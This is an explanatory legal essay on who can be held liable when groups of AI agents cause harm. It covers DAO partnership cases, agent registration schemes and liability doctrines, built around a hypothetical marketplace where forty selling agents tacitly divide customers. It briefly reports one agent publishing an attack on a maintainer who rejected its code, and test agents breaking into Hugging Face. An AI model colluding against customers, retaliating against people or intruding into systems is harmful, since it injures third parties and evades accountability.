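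One of Lido's three founders lived in Cyprus, another on an Australian island territory, and the third's whereabouts were unknown. Samuels therefore also sued four investment firms as Lido's partners. In June 2024, Judge Vince Chhabria let him notify Lido itself by posting a *Notice of Court Order and First Amended Complaint* on its forum. A company called Dolphin CL then appeared and argued that Lido was autonomous software with no human managers.

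In *Andrew Samuels v. Lido DAO, et al* (2024), Judge Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the argument that Lido DAO was only software. According to the complaint, token holders voted on Lido's decisions, and Lido kept a treasury and had more than 70 employees, so it was "an entity run by people". Chhabria then considered Samuels's allegations about each investor.

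| Investor | Alleged role in Lido | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | Bought 10% of the tokens, guided development and contributed code | Stayed in the case |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Spent $70 million and promised to take part in governance | Stayed in the case |
| Dragonfly | Spent $25 million, voted its tokens in favour of selling itself more, and looked forward to being "more active in governance" | Stayed in the case |
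| Robot Ventures | Joined a purchase of 30 million tokens, and Lido called it a strategic partner | Dismissed |

The court dismissed the claims against Robot Ventures because Samuels had not alleged that it took part in running Lido or had said it would. In *Sarcuni*, by contrast, holding tokens was enough to keep a defendant in the case. Chhabria acknowledged that he did not yet know who Lido's partners were. Further evidence might show that only the founders were partners, or that everyone with a token was.

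Eric Goldman, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, sees no clear way to separate partners from other token holders, since every token carries a vote. Davis Wright Tremaine objects in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* that the ruling can make a partner of an investor who merely intended to take part, and that a defendant cannot disprove its intentions so early in the case. The ruling also discourages members from supervising a group, since those who do so risk unlimited liability while passive holders may escape it.

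Reyes and Hurt (2025), in *The Contractarian Joint Venture*, object more broadly that partnership law traditionally lets people pick their partners, because each partner has to trust the others with their own money. They compare a software developer in one of these cases to an artist who paints one section of a community mural and later has to pay because somebody else's section infringed a copyright. One of their proposals is to presume that a DAO is not a partnership. In *Sarcuni*, however, the judge noted that the founders could have registered a company with limited liability but did not, and that they had said the DAO would "insulate" the service from regulators.

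The Lido case has produced little published case law since 2024. Law360's *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al* reports that in January 2025 the law firm Susman Godfrey asked to become co-lead counsel for the investors. Bloomberg Government's *Sue Or Be Sued* (September 2025) found that no court had yet ruled on the merits that a DAO could be sued. All litigation over the question had been in California federal courts, and no DAO had appeared in court to contest it.

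### Opting into a legal form: Wyoming's DUNA

Members who want to avoid this position can choose a legal form in advance. In 2024 Wyoming created one for DAOs, the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA). A DUNA needs at least 100 members who join by mutual consent for a common nonprofit purpose and choose to come under the statute. They can do this by agreement, without the filings a company needs, and can register someone to receive legal documents for the group.

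A DUNA is a legal entity separate from its members. It can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Creditors can claim its assets, but members do not owe its debts merely because they are members. It may run a business at a profit, but it must put the profit towards its nonprofit purpose. It cannot pay dividends, though it may pay members reasonable amounts for their work.

The DUNA statute turns an informal group into something close to a company and caps what its members can lose. This suits members who are willing to identify a common purpose and stay within the rules. A group that wants to avoid lawsuits altogether has less reason to use it, because a DUNA gives claimants an obvious defendant.

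### The undertaking in EU competition law

European judges have gone further in disregarding legal form. EU competition law applies to "undertakings", and in *Höfner and Elser v Macrotron* (1991) the Court of Justice defined an undertaking as any entity engaged in an economic activity, whatever its legal status or source of funds. The Court therefore treated a German public employment office as an undertaking when it recruited business executives.

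An undertaking can contain several legal persons. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009), the Court upheld the European Commission's fine on the parent company of a chemicals group for its subsidiaries' part in a cartel that sold choline chloride, an animal feed additive. It did so because the parent and its subsidiaries formed one economic unit. Where a parent owns all of a subsidiary's shares, the Court presumes that the parent has decisive influence over the subsidiary unless the parent produces evidence to show otherwise.

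However, an undertaking cannot itself pay a fine, so *Akzo Nobel* requires the Commission to name the legal person that will pay and to send its formal objections to that person. The law identifies the group by an economic test, but the Commission brings it to court and collects from it through a company or human.

*Sumal v Mercedes Benz Trucks España* (2021) extended this to claims by customers. The Commission had fined Daimler, the German parent company, for its part in a truck makers' cartel. A Spanish customer, Sumal, sued Daimler's Spanish subsidiary to recover the extra money it had paid for two trucks. The Court allowed victims to sue a subsidiary instead of its parent if the two belong to the same economic unit and the subsidiary's business is linked to the infringement, for example because it sells the products the cartel covered.

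Treating a group as a single undertaking would not always help a regulator. The EU ban on anticompetitive agreements applies to dealings between separate undertakings, and in *Viho v Commission* (1996) the Court held that it does not cover agreements between a company and subsidiaries that have no real independence. If the forty sellers of processor time were one undertaking, dividing customers among themselves would be an internal matter, like a shop assigning customers to its staff. The regulator would have to argue instead that the undertaking as a whole dominated the market and had abused its position.

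### Racketeering and the association in fact

US criminal law recognises even looser groups. The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) of 1970 makes it a crime to conduct an enterprise's affairs through a pattern of racketeering, meaning repeated crimes from a list in the statute. An enterprise can be a company or an "association in fact", which is a group of individuals who work together without any legal form.

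The leading case is *Boyle v. United States* (2009), about a gang that broke into banks' night-deposit boxes during the 1990s. The gang had a core of regular members but no leader, hierarchy or long-term plan. The Supreme Court held that an association in fact needs only a purpose, relationships among the people associated with it, and enough time to pursue that purpose. It does not need a name, regular meetings, fixed roles or rules for making decisions.

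This test is easier to satisfy than List and Pettit's account of group agency, since the gang had no settled way to form a group view. The law can require less because it does not put the enterprise on trial. Prosecutors charge the people who took part in its affairs, and those people go to prison or lose their property, including their stake in the enterprise. Private victims can sue the same people for three times their losses, and neither they nor prosecutors have to serve papers on the gang.

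### Where the devices fail for the forty sellers

None of these devices would make the forty sellers of processor time answerable as one group.

| Device | The 32 agents of the five known firms | The eight agents with no traceable owner |
|---|---|---|
| General partnership | Each firm keeps its own takings, so the firms do not co-own a business | No known co-owners |
| Unincorporated association | Five persons, but they never agreed to join one another | Their owners may be persons, but nothing shows that they joined anything |
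| DUNA | Five possible members out of the 100 needed, and no nonprofit purpose | Nobody to opt in |
| EU undertaking | Five undertakings, each with a firm that can pay | Economic activity, but nobody to fine |
| Association in fact | Possibly a group, but dividing a market is not one of RICO's listed crimes | Nobody to charge |

The agents' lack of personhood is not the obstacle for the five firms, because a court would look past the agents to the firms, which are legal persons, and ask what they had agreed to do together. Each firm accepted the operator's terms, but that does not make them members of a common enterprise, just as renting space in the same mall does not make two shops partners.

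The firms' position would change if the agents paid their profits into a shared account and voted on how to spend it. A claimant could then compare the firms to the token holders in *Sarcuni*, who governed a treasury together and could pay it out to themselves. If the claim succeeded, each firm would be liable for the whole $3 million overcharge, including the $600,000 from the eight agents with no traceable owner.

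The firms might reply that they never knew their agents had joined a fund. Orrick inferred consent from token holders keeping their tokens, and a judge could similarly infer a firm's consent from its decision to leave its agents running. That inference would be easier to justify if the firm received statements showing its share of the fund than if the agents had set up the fund on their own.

This question may soon come up in a DAO. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents that have their own blockchain accounts and take part in governance. A judge would probably treat the owner of a token-holding agent as the token holder, because the agent cannot own anything. If the agents have at least two owners, the DAO still has at least two persons in it, however many agents vote. If one person owns all the agents, there is no association, but a claimant can sue that person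 directly.

The eight agents may have owners whom nobody can trace, or no owners at all. Untraceable owners are still persons. Bloomberg Government notes that a group can be an unincorporated association even if some of its members cannot be identified, although some jurisdictions are stricter. If the eight agents belonged to anonymous people who had knowingly set up a joint fund, a court could follow *Ooki DAO*, approve notice through the agents' marketplace accounts and enter a default judgment.

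An agent may also have no owner, for instance because the company that ran it has dissolved and nobody took over its assets. The reasoning in the DAO cases does not apply to a group of such agents. Orrick relied on the choices token holders had made, and Chhabria relied on the fact that people ran Lido, but these agents have nobody whose choices a court could examine.

US courts have already ruled on software that nobody controls. In 2022 the Treasury placed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program that obscures the origin of cryptocurrency. As Reyes and Hurt recount, a trial judge upheld the sanctions in 2023, treating the program's developers and the people who voted on changes as members of one group. An appeals court reversed the decision in 2024, holding that the Treasury had no power to block the parts of the program that nobody could alter or shut off, because they were not property.

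### Amending the definitions to admit agents

Legislators could try to close this gap by rewriting California's definition to cover two or more persons *or AI agents*. A court could then name the eight agents as a single defendant even if they had no owners.

The change would need more than those three words, because the definition also requires mutual consent. Agents can send one another messages of agreement, but the forty sellers divided their market without doing so. *Boyle* might be a better model, because investigators can look for its elements of purpose, relationships and duration in records of what agents did. Lawmakers would have to require more than coordination, or agents that happened to follow similar pricing rules could be treated as an association.

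The amendment would do little to compensate victims. If the eight agents had $90,000 in their marketplace accounts, victims who won a judgment for the agents' $600,000 share of the overcharge could recover at most $90,000. Members of an ordinary partnership must also pay its debts from their own savings, but an agent has no savings.

Orders to stop would be more useful than orders to pay. With a judgment like the one in *Ooki DAO*, hosting companies can take down a website even if the defendant ignores the court. A judgment against the eight agents could likewise support an order for the operator to close their accounts. But if the customers had a claim against the operator, a court might be able to order this without a judgment against the agents.

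Allowing a group of agents to be a defendant could also help the firms behind it escape liability, since they may argue that only the group is responsible. The bZx founders hoped for a similar escape when they moved their platform into a DAO, but failed because the law treated them as members. An amendment would therefore have to make the group liable in addition to its owners, not instead of them.

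In the four states that have banned AI personhood, AI agents might not be able to join an association. A legislature could list agents as members without calling them persons, but members may have obligations, and Utah's ban covers obligations as well as rights. Listing agents as members could therefore conflict with Utah's ban unless the legislature amended the ban too.

Legislators could avoid the question of membership by letting claimants sue the money itself. US courts sometimes hear claims against property, such as a ship or the proceeds of a crime, and Chhabria's opinion mentions an earlier lawsuit whose defendants included internet domain names. Legislators would have to extend such claims to overcharges by AI agents. A claimant could then name the eight accounts that hold the $90,000 as defendants, and the court would not need to decide whether the agents form a group. Any owner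 who wanted the money back would have to come forward and prove it was theirs.

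## Identifying the agents in a group and the people behind them

A claim against eight marketplace accounts can recover only the money still in them. To recover more, or to keep the sellers from returning under new names, someone has to establish which agents took part and who ran them. Identification also matters in competition law, which treats forty accounts owned by forty rivals differently from forty owned by one person. And an operator cannot run the behavioural test for collective agency, by raising costs for ten of the sellers, if a seller can close its account halfway through and open another.

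Governments identify people and companies by making registration a condition of using the law, but AI agents have no equivalent. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that a firm must register with a state before it can sue or be sued there, and that people need birth records and identity documents to use the legal system.

### Thin and thick identity

In *How to Count AIs*, the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties an act to the human or company behind it, while thick identity ties it to a particular agent, understood as a lasting unit with stable, coherent goals.

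They imagine somebody in 2030 who asks an AI assistant to fix a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and works with a cluster of small open models that probe the router. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because its internet connection has been running through a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist, and one key decision is logged under a version of Claude that nobody claims.

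To establish thin identity, an investigator must find out who sent the agent. The agent's name is little help because many people use Claude and an agent can call itself anything. To establish thick identity, the investigator must decide whether the assistant and its copies are one actor, eighteen actors, or parts of a larger one that includes the other companies' models.

Thin identity resembles the know-your-customer rules that require banks to check who their clients are. Arbel and his co-authors expect even honest people to resist thin identity, because anyone who runs agents risks liability for what the agents do and would therefore prefer them to be hard to trace.

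They also want thick identity because human liability cannot prevent every harm. If a shop worker attacks a customer, a court may hold the employer liable for ordering or carelessly allowing the attack, but the worker could usually have prevented it most easily. An agent's owner is often in the employer's position. The owner may take reasonable care and still not know what the agent will do, and watching every step would cost more than the agent saves. A penalty that took away something the agent needed for its goals might deter it, provided the penalty fell on the right agent and that agent still existed.

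In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson doubts that the right agent will be easy to find. An agent is typically a short program that repeatedly calls a language model, and the same program can call several models with different memories. A fine on an account may therefore miss whatever made the decision. Arbel and his co-authors would avoid counting agents directly by having them act through companies that the agents run and humans own.

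Thin identity is enough to bill one of the five known firms for its agent's $75,000 share of the overcharge. Thick identity matters if the operator wants to punish the agent for what it did in round 100, but the firm replaced the agent's model in round 150. A register can show who owned the agent in both rounds, but an unchanged account number doesn't prove that the agent still has the same goals.

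### Six layers from transport law

Shruti Rajagopalan of George Mason University's Mercatus Center focuses on finding the human behind an agent. In a July 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, she argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing agents. The law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, from Roman corporate bodies to Hindu idols and rivers, but it has always dealt with them through human officeholders whom it could find, question and replace. Some agents have no such human, and she finds that every liability doctrine she tests fails when nobody can identify a developer or deployer.

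Her alternative has six layers, which she draws from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers (trucking and bus companies). These sets of rules overlap, so a layer can have counterparts in several of them.

Registration records who is behind an agent before it acts. The approach is modeled on shipping, where every vessel is supposed to have the nationality of some state and a warship may board one that has none. Rajagopalan would similarly presume that an agent is unlawful if it cannot present a registration, and any provider that follows the rules could refuse to serve it.

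Identification means that an agent discloses its registration when it acts. The closest comparison is drone law. US rules require most drones to broadcast an identifier in flight. Anyone nearby can receive it, but only the authorities can match it to an owner. According to a passage that Pearson quotes, an agent would show its identifier to the sites it visits, the interfaces it calls and the parties it trades with, so that a court could later trace an act back to the agent's registration.

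Verification checks that the disclosure is true, since an agent could present a number copied from somebody else. Port inspectors similarly board foreign ships to compare their certificates with their condition, and US regulators audit new trucking companies in their first year. An agent's counterparty would need to check that the agent holds the credential it presents, and a registrar would need to check that the person named exists and agreed to answer for the agent. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, find that today's protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible or whether that person validly gave the agent its authority.

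Before an agent handles money, financial responsibility requires proof that somebody can pay. An American company that hauls ordinary freight between states must carry at least $750,000 of liability cover. Rajagopalan would scale an agent's backing to what it may do. Owners could evade a fixed minimum per agent. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank notes that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can spread a business across many of them with little money in each. A register that records common ownership makes this harder, because a regulator can add up the risks of all of one owner's agents.

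Lifecycle traceability means keeping a record of an agent's history. Aircraft sellers in the United States must hand over maintenance records, and an agent's records would similarly have to cover changes of model, instructions and owner, as well as copying and retirement. Without such records, agents might abandon an old identity, much as trucking companies known as "chameleon carriers" close after safety violations and reopen under a new name. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the essential requirements of the EU's AI Act.

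Suspension stops the activity, as when California suspended the driverless-car company Cruise's permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. A court can sell an arrested ship even if nobody knows who owns it. Suspending an agent would mean that marketplaces, hosting companies and payment firms all stopped accepting its identifier.

These regimes work partly because aircraft and trucks are expensive, visible and hard to replace. An agent's owner who loses a registration can start a new copy in seconds. Records of copying therefore matter much more for agents than for aircraft, because without them a suspended owner would just open another account.

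### Registers that owners might want to join

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) also starts from registration but wants to make it attractive. His basic tier gives an agent a unique identifier, which makes it visible to the legal system. The standard tier turns the agent into a "legal-governance object" with defined attributes and offers legal protections in return. The incentive is limited liability, borrowed from corporate law, which courts could set aside in cases of abuse, as they sometimes do with sham companies. The full tier requires a financial bond and a human- and machine-readable contract for settling disputes.

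The register would run on a blockchain, and Werbach expects its data to help insurers price the risks of agents. Insurance would then attract more owners to the register without a government mandate.

Limited liability might well persuade the five known firms to register, but their customers could then no longer recover losses above the limit. The cap would do little to attract the owners of the other eight sellers, if they have owners, because someone nobody can find gains nothing from it.

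Access to markets might be a better incentive. A US Senate bill, S. 5051, would require large platforms to let users delegate their access rights to AI agents, and to make their services work with registered agents. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Federal Trade Commission would register agent providers, and the providers would have to certify that they meet duties on data use, privacy and cybersecurity. Registration would help an investigator find the provider, but the provider would still have to identify the customer running the agent.

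### Recording copies, mergers and delegation

Agents, unlike people, can be copied, split and merged. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) argue that each agent's identifier must track it through these changes, and must work for an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds as well as one that exists for 20 years. Their proposal builds on earlier work such as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which called for shared systems that attribute agents' actions to their users or to other legal entities.

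Under the scheme Hadfield and colleagues describe, an owner registers an agent with a third party and receives a pseudonymous identifier. The identifier shows that someone is responsible for the agent without revealing who. A separate profile lists the model, the tests it has undergone, its provider, the agent's owner, what the agent may do, and who authorised it to do so. A trading partner can ignore all this, confirm only that the identifier exists, or ask for particular details from the profile before a riskier deal.

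Digital signatures could connect an agent to its sub-agents. Each agent holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. When an agent creates a sub-agent, it signs a statement containing the new agent's public key, the tasks it may perform and when its authority ends. A sub-agent that creates another does the same. An investigator can then check the signatures back to the registered agent, even after the sub-agents have shut down.

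The same records would stop an owner from escaping a suspension by copying the agent nine times and closing the original, because all nine copies would list the same parent and the suspension could apply to each of them. Mergers are harder to handle because the new agent may have two owners, only one of whom did anything wrong. Under a strict rule, the merged agent would inherit every open penalty, so owners could not escape a penalty by merging. The rule would also make careful owners wary of merging with an agent whose past they had not checked.

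### Following one price quote

Suppose the marketplace requires signatures and delegation records from all forty sellers but does not require them to register an owner. In round 212, a customer receives a price quote from a sub-agent that a seller created only for that round.

| Record | If the seller belongs to a known firm | If it is one of the eight others |
|---|---|---|
| Signed quote | Leads to the sub-agent | Leads to the sub-agent |
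| Delegation record | Leads to the seller, which allowed the sub-agent only to quote prices | Leads to the seller, with the same limits |
| Marketplace account | The firm's name | An email address and a cryptocurrency wallet |
| Hosting bill | The firm's contract with a cloud company | A foreign reseller that took payment in advance |
| Approval of the seller's instructions | A named employee | Nobody |

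The trail identifies all eight agents but not the people behind them. An investigator might still learn something about the group from it. For example, if one wallet had paid for all eight accounts, they would probably have a single controller, who would hold a fifth of the market.

Something similar has already happened outside marketplaces. An agent built with the OpenClaw platform published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a programming library, after he rejected its code. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* reports that the person responsible later contacted him anonymously to explain that the agent had acted with little oversight. Shambaugh knew which agent had attacked him but had nobody to hold to account. By contrast, Hadfield and colleagues note that investigators traced the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026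 back to OpenAI.

Long chains of delegation break more easily. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center warns that an agent may divide a task among thousands of sub-agents, leaving a chain of decisions that no human can easily reconstruct. Software could follow the signatures through a chain that long, but the chain would break if one sub-agent passed on its work without a record.

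Even a complete trail for a known firm may lead to people who did not know about the agent. Blycha and colleagues believe staff in most organisations already use agents without approval, often without the directors knowing. They argue that directors ought to know, so ignorance should not excuse them.

Finding the firm also does not prove that it did wrong, because the quote looks ordinary by itself. The division of customers shows up only in the combined records of all forty sellers.

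### Privacy, open models, foreign hosts and false names

A register of agents could expose much of their owners' business, and people might have to keep proving that they are not agents. Hadfield and colleagues compare their agent identifiers to licence plates, which mean little to passers-by but let the authorities find a driver. They suggest that a neutral third party hold sensitive details and disclose them only through due legal process.

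That protection can hide a group as well as an individual. The identifiers in their scheme are "pairwise", which in identity systems normally means that each trading partner sees a different one. Two customers who compared their experiences could not tell whether the same seller had turned them both away. Somebody, such as the registrar, must be able to link the identifiers, and the law would have to specify when.

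Anyone can run an agent on their own computer using an openly downloadable model. No developer can make such an agent carry an identifier, and checks at cloud companies would miss it. But to sell processor time, the agent still needs other parties, so a marketplace can require it to register first. Hadfield and colleagues would likewise ask for more identification for riskier actions, such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. A low-risk agent, such as one that only writes poems at home, could do without an identifier.

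Owners could also host or register agents in countries that require little disclosure. Shipowners have long registered ships in lenient states, and ports have responded by inspecting foreign ships themselves. *How to Count AIs* similarly suggests imposing requirements where agents need access to American markets or computing power. This would protect the customers of a marketplace that follows the rules, but not people who deal with the same agents elsewhere.

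False registration is more troublesome because an agent may pass verification even though the person answerable for it is fictitious or a victim of identity theft, as Stephen T pointed out in an individual response to a Financial Stability Board consultation. A registrar could reduce this problem by confirming directly with the named person that they accept responsibility, and by asking again at intervals. These checks would not catch a real person paid by an agent or its owner to act as a front. Pearson notes that such a person may have too little money to compensate anyone.

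All these objections concern agents that would remain outside the system, and the main reply is to make it harder for those agents to operate. Pearson suggests that anyone who deals with an unregistered agent could be liable for its conduct, which would give marketplaces and hosting companies a reason to refuse it. Such a rule would mostly affect agents that were already fairly law-abiding, since determined ones would still find ways around it.

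The operator of the processor marketplace earns fees from all forty sellers, so it probably would not turn eight of them away without a rule like this. If it did, some of their owners might identify themselves so they could keep selling there. If none did, customers would lose a fifth of their supply, and the five remaining firms might find it easier to keep prices high than the forty sellers did.

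## Who pays for harm caused by a group of agents

The forty sellers' customers have lost $3 million, and they will bear that loss unless a court or legislature shifts it to somebody else. To recover the money in court, they must show that somebody broke a rule. US antitrust law prohibits agreements to divide a market, but competitors who leave one another's customers alone without an agreement generally break no law. Suppose that legislators have made such overcharges recoverable, or that investigators have found evidence of an agreement.

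### Five doctrines and three situations

Rajagopalan, who designed the six-layer registration scheme, distinguishes AI agents that one firm both builds and deploys, agents whose developer and deployer are separate companies that a claimant can identify, and agents for which the claimant can identify neither. Marginal Revolution reports that she tests each situation against agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability.

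Claims are simplest when one firm both builds and uses the agents. Pearson points out that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had built the models, removed their safety guardrails for testing and run the test. To bring a claim, Hugging Face would not have had to work out whether the builder or the user was at fault.

When the developer and the deployer are separate, each can blame the other. Agency law makes a principal (the person an agent acts for) responsible for what the agent does within the authority the principal gave or appeared to give. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that agency law does not strictly apply to a language model, because the model cannot consent to act for anyone. It still predicts that courts will treat the system as the deployer's instrument, because the deployer configured it, gave it credentials and presented it to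 the public as acting on the deployer's behalf.

That leaves out the developer. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that developers have a persistent and largely hidden influence over agents that supposedly act for their users, and that agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with these developers. For example, one of the five firms might tell its agent to win new customers, while the developer's training has made the agent reluctant to start a price war. The developer would then have helped determine how the agent carried out the firm's instruction.

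A customer could also argue that the deployer was careless. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, distinguish negligent selection (choosing an unsuitable agent without reasonable checks) from negligent supervision (failing to monitor it properly afterwards). Negligent supervision is the more promising claim against the five firms, because a manager who saw profit margins double by round 50 while the firm lost no customers had reason to investigate.

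When the claimant can identify neither company, all five doctrines fail because nobody fills the role of the responsible person. The point at which each one fails depends on what the claimant has to prove under it.

| Doctrine | What the claimant must show | Where the claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agency law | A principal authorised the agent, and the act fell within that authority | Immediately, because the claimant cannot name a principal |
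| Negligence | The defendant owed the claimant care, took too little and so caused the loss | The claimant can prove the loss, but there is nobody whose conduct a court could judge |
| Products liability | A defect in a product caused the harm, and the defendant made or sold the product | Tests of the software may reveal a defect, but the claimant cannot name a maker or seller |
| Enterprise liability | The loss is a typical cost of the defendant's business, which profits from the activity and can spread the cost | The loss may be typical of the trade, but no known business is carrying it on |
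| Strict liability | The defendant carried on an abnormally dangerous activity that caused the harm | The claimant need not prove carelessness, but must still say who carried on the activity |

Stricter rules therefore do not help. Even if a legislature presumed that every agent is defective and that every defect caused the loss, the claimant would still have nobody to sue. Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood alone would not help either. The claimant could then name a defendant, but that defendant would have no representative to answer for it, no assets to pay with and nobody to make it stop.

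Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, doubts that AI puts this much strain on ordinary law, and uses the term "technological exceptionalism" for the assumption that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing liability rules to handle. Rajagopalan's conclusion about the third situation does not depend on that assumption, because in that situation there is no defendant, however well the software is understood. Herbosch and Rajagopalan could still disagree about how common the situation is. Pearson mentions several ways it can arise. For example, an owner may die while the agent keeps running, or several people may modify and merge models until no one is clearly the creator.

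The 32 agents of the known firms fall into the second situation. The other eight fall between the second and the third, because nobody can find their owners but the customers know which companies developed their models. Gabison and Xian note that a person harmed by a product in the United States can claim against any party in its supply chain, so the customers might sue those developers.

The customers would probably struggle to win a product liability claim against the developers. The agents stopped undercutting each other only after the developers had supplied the models, and a developer would argue that a model that learns from its losses is working properly. American courts also generally reject product liability claims for purely financial loss, which is all the customers suffered.

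*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes another possibility, unjust enrichment, under which a court makes a company hand over profits gained unjustly at other people's expense. Customers would not have to prove a defect, but they could recover only what the company earned. For example, if the operator kept 5% of every sale, it received $30,000 of the $600,000 overcharge on the eight agents' sales, and the customers could recover at most that amount from it.

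### Agents that bring in other companies' agents

Even when a claimant can identify every company involved, the doctrines work badly for groups. Srinivasan, in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, considers an agent built by company X that passes a task to company Y's agent, which then calls on company Z's. The harm comes from how the three agents interact, and no human chose that combination.

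In products liability, the maker of a sound component is usually not liable for a defect in the finished product, so the claimant seeks damages from the company that assembled it. Here X's agent did the assembling, choosing the other two agents while the task was under way. A court would have to decide whether X "assembled" a product whose parts it had never specified.

The rule that employers are liable for their employees' acts at work has a similar problem. It requires a person to have authorised the work, but the deployer may not know that the agents of Y and Z took part. A claimant could instead sue all three companies as joint wrongdoers. To divide the loss among them, the court would need a record of the messages each agent sent to the next, and Srinivasan notes that most systems don't keep one.

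She proposes that legislators require such records and decide in advance how to divide liability. They could make every developer liable for the whole loss, make each liable for its own share, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. That presumption would suit a chain of delegation that starts with one agent, but it would not help the customers of the forty sellers, because none of the sellers coordinated the others.

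### Treating humans and algorithms as one unit

In *Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations*, Beckers and Teubner (2023) question the search for an individual wrongdoer, because human and algorithmic actions are sometimes so closely intertwined that nobody can attribute the result to either. For example, a purchasing manager and an AI assistant might revise a bid together, each reacting to the other's changes. If the final bid misleads the seller, it may be impossible to say whose idea the misleading part was. Beckers and Teubner would attribute the act to the association of the two, which they treat as a collective actor, and they consider both centralised and distributed ways of holding it accountable.

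The association has no money of its own, so somebody else has to pay. In their earlier book, *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Beckers and Teubner propose a form of enterprise liability for these hybrids. The injured person would claim from a single company, without having to investigate who did what. That company would then divide the cost among the companies behind the association according to each one's benefit and control. If a bid caused the seller a $100,000 loss and the AI provider's share was 30%, the purchasing company might pay the full amount and recover $30,000 from the provider. This arrangement resembles the way the EU fines undertakings.

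The argument depends on humans and algorithms making decisions together, so it does not carry over to a group without human members. The owners of the forty sellers set goals and then left the agents to trade. At most, each firm might form a hybrid with its own agents. The customers would then face five unconnected collective actors, and there would still be no one to pay for harm caused by the other eight agents.

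For interconnected algorithms, whose combined effects nobody can trace to one system or one association, the book proposes a compensation fund instead. The law would define a pool of participants who share the risk, and victims would claim from the fund without showing which participant caused their loss. The fund suits the forty sellers much better than the hybrid model does. The contributors would still have to be people or companies, such as a marketplace operator that takes a share of each agent's sales.

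### The law in force and the pending proposals

Since January 1, 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the National Law Review. The claimant must still prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that others were at fault.

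None of the five firms could therefore avoid liability in California by arguing that its agent had taught itself to leave rivals' customers alone. A firm could still argue that it had made no agreement, or that the other firms' agents had caused most of the overcharge. Srinivasan criticises the rule for assuming a single system with an identifiable developer, deployer and user. When the systems of three companies interact, the rule removes a defence but does not help a court divide the loss.

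Similarly, English law leaves open how to attribute damage when several AI systems contribute to it. According to Blycha and colleagues, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues legal statements on new technology, concluded in July 2026 that contract, negligence and professional duties can generally deal with unintentional harm from AI, but it did not settle this question.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It replaces a 1985 directive, which still governs older products. The new directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant normally has to prove the defect and its link to the damage, but a court can presume either one if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant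 shows that it is likely. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

But the directive would not help the forty sellers' customers. Only humans can claim under it, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or lost data. A company that overpaid for processor time would have no claim, though a patient hurt because an AI agent cut off the computing power behind a medical monitor might.

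The directive allows member states to compensate victims through national schemes, preferably without public money, when no company is liable or the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. A compensation fund for harm by untraceable agents would therefore have some precedent in EU law. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in AI cases, but it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

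The United States has no federal liability law for AI, though members of Congress have proposed several. The most relevant to ownerless agents is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

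A rule like that could give the customers a defendant for the $600,000, because they know who developed the eight agents' models even though they cannot find the owners. It would also encourage developers to test how their models interact in a market. The developers could fairly object that they did not choose the market, set the agents' goals or see their prices. They would have to raise fees for all their users to cover harm caused by a few unknown owners' agents. Courts would also have to decide whether leaving a rival's customers alone is an "action" against those customers.

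Other drafts concentrate on how a developer and a deployer should share liability for one system.

| Proposal | Treatment of developers and deployers |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 | Developers are liable for defective design and failure to warn. Deployers are liable for unauthorised modifications or misuse, but can ask to leave the case if the developer is available and solvent |
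| Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026 | Developers are liable for several kinds of harm, including financial harm. If developer and deployer both contributed, the claimant can recover everything from either |

Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* describes the first of these, and Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) describes the second. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat also circulated a draft in October 2026 that would make it easier to sue developers for damages.

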